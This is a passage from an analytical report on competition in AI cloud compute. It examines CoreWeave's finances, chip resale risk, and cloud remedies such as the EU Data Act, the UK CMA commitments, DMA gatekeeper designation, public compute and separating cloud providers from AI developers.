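CoreWeave depends less on one customer than it used to, but its largest customer still brought in about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than CoreWeave's interest expense. Nebius, another neocloud, received 33% of its revenue from its largest customer in the same quarter. Sean warns that CoreWeave identifies its largest customers only by letters, which it can reassign from one period to the next. The table therefore doesn't show whether any particular customer bought less.

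CoreWeave says its customers include hyperscalers, which can rent the chips out again to developers. If a neocloud had 15% of all rented chips and a third of those went to hyperscalers in this way, it would control only 10% in the market where developers buy. Its total revenue would then overstate the competition it provides by half.

### How much of the money is sunk?

An entrant that leaves the market may be able to recover part of what it spent on chips by reselling them. Suppose it buys chips for $50,000 each and rents them out 90% of the time for two years at $1.50 an hour after running costs, earning about $23,700 per chip. If it then sells each chip for $30,000, it gains $3,700 per chip before interest. If a new generation of chips has pushed the resale price down to $10,000, the entrant loses $16,300 per chip, or $163 million on 10,000 chips.

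This risk is worse because a cloud provider is most likely to want to leave the market when rental prices are low, and other providers will then be selling chips too. A single provider that fails in a strong market can recover much of its spending, but if the whole industry has built too much, providers can't recover most of what they spent.

Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports CoreWeave's statement in late 2026 that rents for two older generations of Nvidia chips, Ampere and Hopper, had risen by 30–50% in a quarter. This suggests the chips stay useful for longer than many investors feared, although a shortage can make even an inefficient chip worth renting. CoreWeave's depreciation in the first quarter implies an average life of about six years across all its equipment. If the AI chips become uneconomic after four years, its accounts understate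 their cost.

Long contracts can protect a cloud provider from this risk. finanzen.at's *CoreWeave* (2026), an investor column, claims that customers' commitments fully repay CoreWeave's hardware debt during the first contract. If so, the developer bears most of the cost of obsolescence, and the provider could later rent out its old chips very cheaply and still profit. But the claim depends on customers being able to pay for the whole term.

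Leasing a data centre also reduces an entrant's upfront spending, but it does not make it easy to leave the market. CoreWeave's data-centre leases generally last five to fifteen years. Those that had already begun had an average of eleven years left, and it had signed leases worth more than $40 billion that had not yet begun. Three-quarters of the revenue it had under contract in March was due within four years, so it will need new customers, and probably new chips, for many of its buildings long before the leases end.

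Fast obsolescence can also help entrants. When a much better chip comes out, an established cloud's older clusters become less of an advantage, and a newcomer can compete for the next round of contracts with the new chip. The newcomer will lose more if it fails, but it doesn't have to match everything its competitors built over the previous ten years.

### Does the neoclouds' growth prove that the market is contestable?

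CoreWeave's rapid growth and the large number of GPU clouds are strong evidence that companies can enter the AI compute market, but weaker evidence that the threat of entry keeps prices down. Many of these providers entered or expanded when demand was growing extremely fast, and they might not have done so if demand had been stable.

CoreWeave's entry was also very different from the hit-and-run entry in Baumol's theory, because a company with leases of up to sixteen years can't leave as soon as the incumbents cut their prices. Long customer contracts partly protect CoreWeave, since a hyperscaler that lowers its prices later can't win back a customer that has already committed. Competition can therefore be strong when a large developer chooses who will build its next cluster, and weak afterwards.

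The entrant still depends on Nvidia. Gulf News reports that Nvidia supplies most of CoreWeave's chips, and that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of the company's spending in 2027. So neoclouds can compete with hyperscalers without reducing Nvidia's market power.

An entrant also has little reason to charge less during a shortage. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Intrator said the company could have sold all its capacity immediately but was holding some back. Holding capacity back doesn't by itself prove market power, because CoreWeave might be saving chips for better contracts or a wider range of customers, and a provider without a large market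 share gains little from keeping chips idle to raise the general price.

CoreWeave's profits don't suggest that it earns much from market power either. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, puts its pre-tax return on capital at 2–3%. He has an interest in a low figure, but the accounts support it. CoreWeave's annualised third-quarter operating profit is about 2% of its debt alone, or 3% on the company's preferred adjusted measure. AWS, by comparison, returned at least 23% a year on the CMA's most cautious measure. CoreWeave is still building many of its clusters, so its return could rise as they begin to earn money. If it stays near 3%, lenders and shareholders will eventually stop funding new entrants.

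### Signs of strain

CoreWeave's finances worried investors in late 2026. International Business Times reports that its shares fell about 42% in the month before its November results, then jumped almost 20% the day after them. Its finance chief ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at the interest rates then on offer. An analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) calls it "a structurally challenged business". CoreWeave could still raise money, however. Lenders had just agreed to the $2.6 billion loan for shorter contracts, and investors had bought about $4.2 billion of its convertible bonds.

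Supplier delays can also hurt a company that has to start repaying its loans. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because one data-centre supplier was late, according to StatementDog's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The customer contracts kept their value, but the revenue moved into the following year. CoreWeave had tried to buy Core Scientific, a data-centre operator, for $9 billion to gain more control over its data-centre supply. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer as too low, and CoreWeave chose not to raise it, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports.

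If a neocloud failed, its lenders could take over the subsidiary that owned its chips and find another operator. A developer in the middle of a training run might still face a costly interruption, and one that had paid in advance might not get all its money back. The effect on competition would depend on who bought the neocloud. If a hyperscaler with 30% of AI chip rental bought a neocloud with 13%, the HHI would rise by 780 points, far above the 100-point threshold in the US guidelines. If a neocloud with 2% bought it instead, the HHI would rise by 52 points.

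## Which remedies for cloud competition have worked?

Most cloud remedies so far have aimed to make leaving a provider cheaper and easier, though a competition authority can also try to stop a hyperscaler from buying a failed neocloud. Departing customers now pay less to transfer their data, but there is little public evidence that more customers are leaving or that compute has become cheaper as a result.

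These remedies also do little for frontier training. In the earlier example, a developer spends $5.4 million on moving a training run, of which only $0.5 million is for transferring the data.

| Remedy | Barrier it targets | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Switching charges, incompatible services | In force; charges end on 12 January 2027 | Small |
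| Fee waivers by Google, AWS and Microsoft | Egress fees | Available since early 2024 | Small |
| UK commitments by AWS and Microsoft | Egress fees, incompatible services | Partly delivered | Small |
| UK inquiry into Microsoft's business software | Software licences | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 | Almost none |
| EU gatekeeper status for AWS and Azure | Lock-in | Final decision pending | Depends on the duties chosen |
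| Public compute | Shortage of compute | Operating; larger machines planned | Small so far |
| Limits on partnerships, or separation | Clouds' stakes in developers | Proposals only | Possibly large, but untested |

### The Data Act and free exits

The EU's Data Act came into force on 11 January 2024. The CMA's *Appendix N* explains that the Act first barred cloud providers from charging EU customers more for switching than the switch costs. From 12 January 2027, it bans all switching charges.

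Google announced free egress for departing customers on the day the Act came into force, and AWS and Microsoft followed in March. All three made the offer worldwide. Microsoft told the CMA that it had acted in response to the Act, so the law probably helped customers outside Europe too. But providers could choose whether to extend their terms beyond the EU. IBM planned to charge its EU customers at cost until 2027 but did not extend that rate to the UK. Civo, a small British provider, abolished all its egress fees in April 2024, including those for customers who were not leaving.

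The original waivers came with many conditions. AWS required advance approval, and Microsoft gave the credit only after a customer had cancelled every Azure subscription. Customers normally had 60 days to move. AWS and Google based the credit on the amount of data a customer stored, so it covered moving each file only once. The CMA considered AWS's credit insufficient because a customer running two clouds during a move will probably transfer some data more than once.

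The startup in the earlier example would pay $50,000 to move its petabyte of data once. If running both clouds triples its transfers, the bill would be $150,000 and the waiver would cover only a third of it. A single transfer takes about 93 days on a connection of 1 gigabit per second, so the startup would also miss the 60-day deadline.

It is unclear how many customers have used the waivers. AWS's data on take-up list a reason for ineligibility, which suggests that AWS turned some applicants down, but the CMA redacted the details. Fewer than 1% of customers a year were switching when the CMA finished its inquiry, more than a year after the waivers began. The waivers may still have worked, since a provider that fears losing customers may cut its prices before anyone leaves, but nobody has shown that this happened.

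A frontier developer can easily meet the deadline, since it could move 10 petabytes in just over nine days with a connection of 100 gigabits per second. Its contract is a much bigger obstacle. Early termination penalties don't count as switching charges under the Data Act, so the developer in the earlier example could move its data for free and still owe much of the $438 million left on its contract. As adopted in 2023, the Act also exempts services built mainly for one customer from the ban on switching charges, and that exemption might cover a cluster the developer helped to design. The Act doesn't protect an American developer that rents a cluster in Texas.

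### What happened when callers could keep their numbers

Telephone number portability is the closest parallel to cloud remedies that has a measured effect on prices. In a 2007 paper, the economist Brian Viard studied American toll-free numbers. Until May 1993, a business that changed telephone companies had to give up its toll-free number, which it might have printed on every advertisement. As the date when businesses could keep their numbers approached, AT&T cut its margins on contracts that included toll-free calls, relative to contracts that did not.

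Switching costs let a provider charge its existing customers more, but they also give it a reason to offer new customers discounts, because it can profit from them later. In a fast-growing market the discounts could matter more, so removing switching costs could raise prices. Toll-free calling was growing quickly, and prices still fell when switching costs were reduced, which is encouraging for the cloud market.

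Later studies of mobile number portability found effects of different sizes. Minjung Park reported in 2011 that American prices fell by about 1% for the smallest plans and 7% for the largest after customers gained the right to keep their numbers. Moving between clouds can take months, and Sean Lyons's 2006 comparison of countries found that number portability lowered prices and increased switching only where the transfer took less than five days.

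A more basic reason the effect may not carry over to cloud services is that switching clouds takes more work than switching phone companies. A phone number works the same on any network, and one company's calls are much like another's. But a cloud customer that gets its data out for free still has to adapt its software and test the new system. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, free egress would reduce the current provider's price advantage over an equally good rival from 25 to 23 cents per chip-hour. The provider might then have to cut its $2.50 price by 2 cents, though during a shortage it probably wouldn't have to cut it at all.

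Portability is a better precedent for the startup, whose egress bill was a quarter of its annual spending on cloud services. If free egress lowers prices for any customers, it will probably be for those like this startup.

### Britain's voluntary deal

The CMA's inquiry ended in July 2025 with a recommendation to prioritise investigations into whether to give AWS and Microsoft strategic market status (SMS) in cloud services. That status would allow the CMA to impose binding rules on each company. The CMA's board instead accepted voluntary changes from both companies, as it explained in *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (31 March 2026).

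| Barrier | AWS's commitments | Microsoft's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving | Free egress for 180 days instead of 90 | Free egress for 180 days instead of 60, even for leaving a single service |
| Cost of using several clouds | Transfers at cost; a free tier on direct links | Transfers at cost, including on its premium network from UK data centres |
| Links between data centres | Google at once, Microsoft in summer 2026 | AWS by summer 2026, Google in early 2027 |
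| Technical differences | Better tools for managing and securing several clouds | A formal process for rivals to request interoperability |

The startup's 93-day transfer would fit within the longer deadline, but the startup would still pay for repeated transfers during the move unless the provider's terms covered them. AWS clarified in October 2025 that customers can ask for credits for transfers between clouds while they switch.

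The CMA's main argument for accepting the deal was that this was the fastest route to results. It said it could still open formal investigations later. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry that recommended those investigations, told The Stack that the decision was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" and that voluntary changes could help avoid a remedy's unintended consequences. According to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments to address cloud market*, the CMA had also accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google over their app stores.

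Smaller rivals were less pleased. Simon Hansford of Civo told The Stack that voluntary commitments from large technology companies are "difficult to enforce". His colleague Mark Boost predicted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that the commitments would have no real impact. Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, wanted swift action if the companies missed their commitments.

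The objection about enforcement is weaker for egress fees than for the rest of the deal. Both companies agreed to write their fee terms into UK customers' contracts, which customers can enforce without the CMA's help. A promise to develop a better management tool gives customers no comparable right. The deal also does little about government purchasing. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* reports that smaller providers consistently described public procurement as a barrier, and some said that governments did not put contracts out to fair tender. AWS and Microsoft cannot fix this through their own terms, but the CMA has offered to advise the government on it.

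By October 2026, the companies had delivered much of what they promised. The CMA reported that both had removed data transfer fees for customers who change provider, reduced them for customers who use several clouds, and begun to connect their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's. Both had aimed for a link between AWS and Microsoft in the summer, but Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) still listed it as a public preview on 15 October.

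The CMA also said that barriers remained, and agreed with AWS and Microsoft to work on identity and access management, which controls who may use which parts of a cloud system. According to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it asked cloud developers in November about this and about Kubernetes, a program for running applications across many machines. It plans another update in spring 2027. So far, its public summary describes new products and lower fees, but not changes in how many customers switch or what they pay. Both companies have promised to share data on how customers use the new services, which should make it possible to test their effects properly.

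AI tools may eventually lower switching costs more than any of these commitments, without a regulator's help. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching at least somewhat. If agents halved the cost of rewriting software in the earlier example of moving away from Nvidia's chips, the total cost of the move would fall from 39 to 32 cents per chip-hour. That saving is about three times what the 90-day customer gains from free egress.

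### Microsoft's licences

The commitments left out Microsoft's software licences, which the inquiry had also criticised. The CMA saw no material progress on the licences and opened a strategic market status (SMS) investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. In October it proposed to designate Microsoft as having SMS. The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

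The investigation concerns office software, security software, databases, and operating systems for personal computers and servers. The CMA could use it to act on cloud competition too, because it proposes to treat cloud services as an "adjacent activity" that Microsoft's power in software can distort. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) lists three possible remedies:

- Microsoft would have to charge fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory prices for its software whichever cloud hosts it.
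- It could no longer use its licensing practices to favour Azure.
- It would have to change its rules on transferring existing licences to another cloud.

Suppose an insurance company would pay $2 million a year for compute on Azure and $1 million for Microsoft's software. If the same software costs $1.5 million on a rival cloud, the rival must charge less than $1.5 million for compute, more than 25% below Azure's price, to win the customer. Equal software prices would remove that disadvantage, but they would hardly affect a developer's choice of training cluster, because those clusters mostly run Linux, a free operating system.

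Microsoft disputes the proposed designation. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* reports that the company says its products work with competing services and welcomes what it calls the CMA's acknowledgement that its position in cloud does not justify designation. That claim goes further than the CMA's public position. The CMA's board chose to prioritise business software and is keeping a formal cloud investigation under review. Its March decision repeats the inquiry's finding that Microsoft has significant market power in cloud services.

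### Are AWS and Azure gatekeepers?

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on gatekeepers, which are companies whose services are important gateways between businesses and their customers. Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for services other than cloud computing. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets* (2025), dated 18 November, announced two investigations into whether their cloud services should be added and a third into whether the DMA's current duties work for cloud services.

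On 25 June 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be designated under the DMA, although neither meets the numerical thresholds. Its reasons included the clouds' large user bases, high switching costs and long-held market positions (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It also described their AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud. A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI had not yet changed competition in the wider cloud market. The market may have changed since, or the two authorities may have weighed similar evidence differently.

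The Commission had not announced a final decision by 30 November, when CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* quoted two people who expected designation within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply, so a December decision would take full effect in June 2027. The two people said new conditions would apply in addition to the existing duties, but would not say what the new conditions were.

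The new conditions matter because some of the DMA's existing duties fit cloud services poorly. Lawmakers wrote the act mainly for services such as app stores, search engines and social networks.

| Existing DMA duty | Fit with cloud services | Possible benefit for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Let users take their data elsewhere | Good, but overlaps with the Data Act | Small |
| Don't use business customers' private data to compete with them | Good | Protects a developer whose cloud provider also makes AI models |
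| Don't set disproportionate conditions for ending a contract | Good | Possibly large, if it limits long take-or-pay contracts |
| Don't rank your own products above rivals' | Only for a cloud's software marketplace | None |
| Offer access on fair terms | Covers only app stores, search engines and social networks | None |

The ban on using customers' private data would address the FTC staff's concern about what hyperscalers learn from their partners. But no duty in the table would require a cloud provider to offer scarce chips to a partner's rival on the same terms as to the partner. A new condition could require this, and would probably help frontier developers more than all the existing duties combined. The location of the developer and the cluster would still limit its reach, since the DMA covers services offered to users in the EU.

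Amazon objects that Europe's cloud market is already competitive and that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) overlaps with the Data Act. According to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, Amazon argues that the Data Act already covers interoperability between clouds. This is a fair criticism of a second rule on moving data, but not of duties that the Data Act doesn't impose. TechSpot reports that Amazon also says the burden of the DMA could make Europe less competitive.

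Microsoft complains that the Commission is overlooking Google Cloud and Google's Gemini models. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice and cloud* (2026) makes a related point about the British case, where Google was one of the complainants. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's cloud business grew faster than Amazon's or Microsoft's.

A company's fast growth is weak evidence that it has as much market power as a larger rival. If Google has 14% of a market and grows by 40%, it adds the same amount of sales as AWS would with a 28% share and 20% growth. In Europe, AWS has about 30% of the market and Azure 25%, according to TechRadar. The DMA requires an entrenched position, which is harder to show for a company that is still catching up.

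In frontier training, though, Microsoft has a better case. Google designs its own chips, trains its own models on them and supplies Anthropic, so it has as much opportunity as Amazon or Microsoft to favour its own interests. A rule that stopped only AWS and Azure from using developers' private data would leave Google free to use it in the area where Google is strongest.

Supporters of designation want the Commission to go ahead quickly. In *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, from the anti-monopoly campaign group Open Markets Institute, Max von Thun says that Amazon and Microsoft have locked in customers and locked out competitors. The CMA's findings on profits and switching support part of this claim, but they don't show that gatekeeper duties would lower prices.

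### Public compute

None of the remedies discussed so far adds any chips. Governments can add them by building their own clusters, but the ones they run are small by frontier standards. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the UK's largest public AI computer, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. JUPITER in Germany, which the EU partly funded, has about 24,000. The cluster that Anthropic was reportedly leasing from SpaceX had about 50,000 H200s, which belong to the same generation as the GH200. That is roughly nine times as many chips as Isambard-AI has and twice as many as JUPITER has.

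If its chips were equivalent to those in the earlier example, Isambard-AI would need 165 days of exclusive use to do the work that 10,000 chips do in 90 days. No developer could expect exclusive use for that long, because public machines usually divide their time among many research projects. The United States has mostly taken another approach. Since January 2024, a pilot for its National AI Research Resource has given researchers access to computers that government agencies and companies contribute.

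Governments have announced much bigger machines. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy presented plans for Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. The EU has planned several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each of these systems would match one of today's large training clusters, but Anthropic's agreement with Google already covers up to a million TPUs. The public systems' effect on competition would also depend on whether commercial developers could rent them, and at what price.

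Like a new private provider, a public cluster adds supply during a shortage only if its chips would not have gone to someone else. A government can do more by providing what private builders lack, such as a site with a grid connection, if chips are available to fill it. Vouchers for private clouds would be simpler than a public cluster, but while supply is fixed they would mainly let researchers bid against other customers and push prices up.

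Public compute more clearly benefits universities, which cannot sign five-year contracts. That is a good reason to build it, but it isn't evidence that public compute will make frontier training cheaper.

### Exclusive deals and ownership

Regulators have studied the partnerships between cloud providers and developers but have done little to limit them. In 2024 and 2025, the CMA decided that it could not investigate the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, or Google and Anthropic under its merger powers. Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated an end to Microsoft's exclusive supply rights at a time when OpenAI wanted more compute than one provider could easily deliver.

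A ban on exclusivity need not discourage investment. A provider that borrows billions for a data centre needs a developer to promise to pay for it, but doesn't need the developer to promise to buy nothing elsewhere. A very large commitment can still restrict competition almost as much as exclusivity does. If a developer expects to spend $300 billion on compute and has promised $250 billion of it to one cloud, rivals can compete for only the remaining $50 billion. A regulator would also have to look at the size and length of commitments, and strict limits on those could stop some data centres from being built.

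Separation would go further by preventing a cloud provider from owning an AI developer. In 2024, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed separating layers of the AI industry, along with rules against discrimination and public alternatives to private suppliers. In the earlier example, a cloud gives up $43.2 million by leaving chips idle instead of renting them to its partner's rival. With a 30% share of its partner's profits, the cloud gains from refusing only if those profits rise by more than $144 million. If it owned the whole developer, any rise above $43.2 million would be enough. Separation would remove this incentive to refuse, because the cloud would have no share in any developer's profits.

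Google rents chips to Anthropic even though it wholly owns a competing AI lab. This shows that an integrated company can find it worthwhile to supply a rival, but Google also owns part of Anthropic and may be less generous to a rival in which it has no stake. Separating cloud providers from AI developers would also have drawbacks. Google's chip designers and model developers work closely together, and an independent cloud provider might design chips that suit its customers less well. Developers would lose investors who have provided billions of dollars.

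In November 2024, the US Department of Justice proposed a small version of this remedy in its case against Google's search monopoly. Google would have had to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped the demand in March 2025 because it feared unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

A duty not to discriminate would be less disruptive, because it would let a cloud provider keep its stake in a developer but require it to offer that developer's rivals the same terms. When chips are plentiful, a regulator can check compliance fairly easily by comparing prices. In a shortage, it would also have to check who gets chips first, and a provider could justify almost any decision by pointing to the length of a contract or the date of an order. The rule would work better if providers had to publish how they allocate new clusters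 and keep a record of the requests they turn down.
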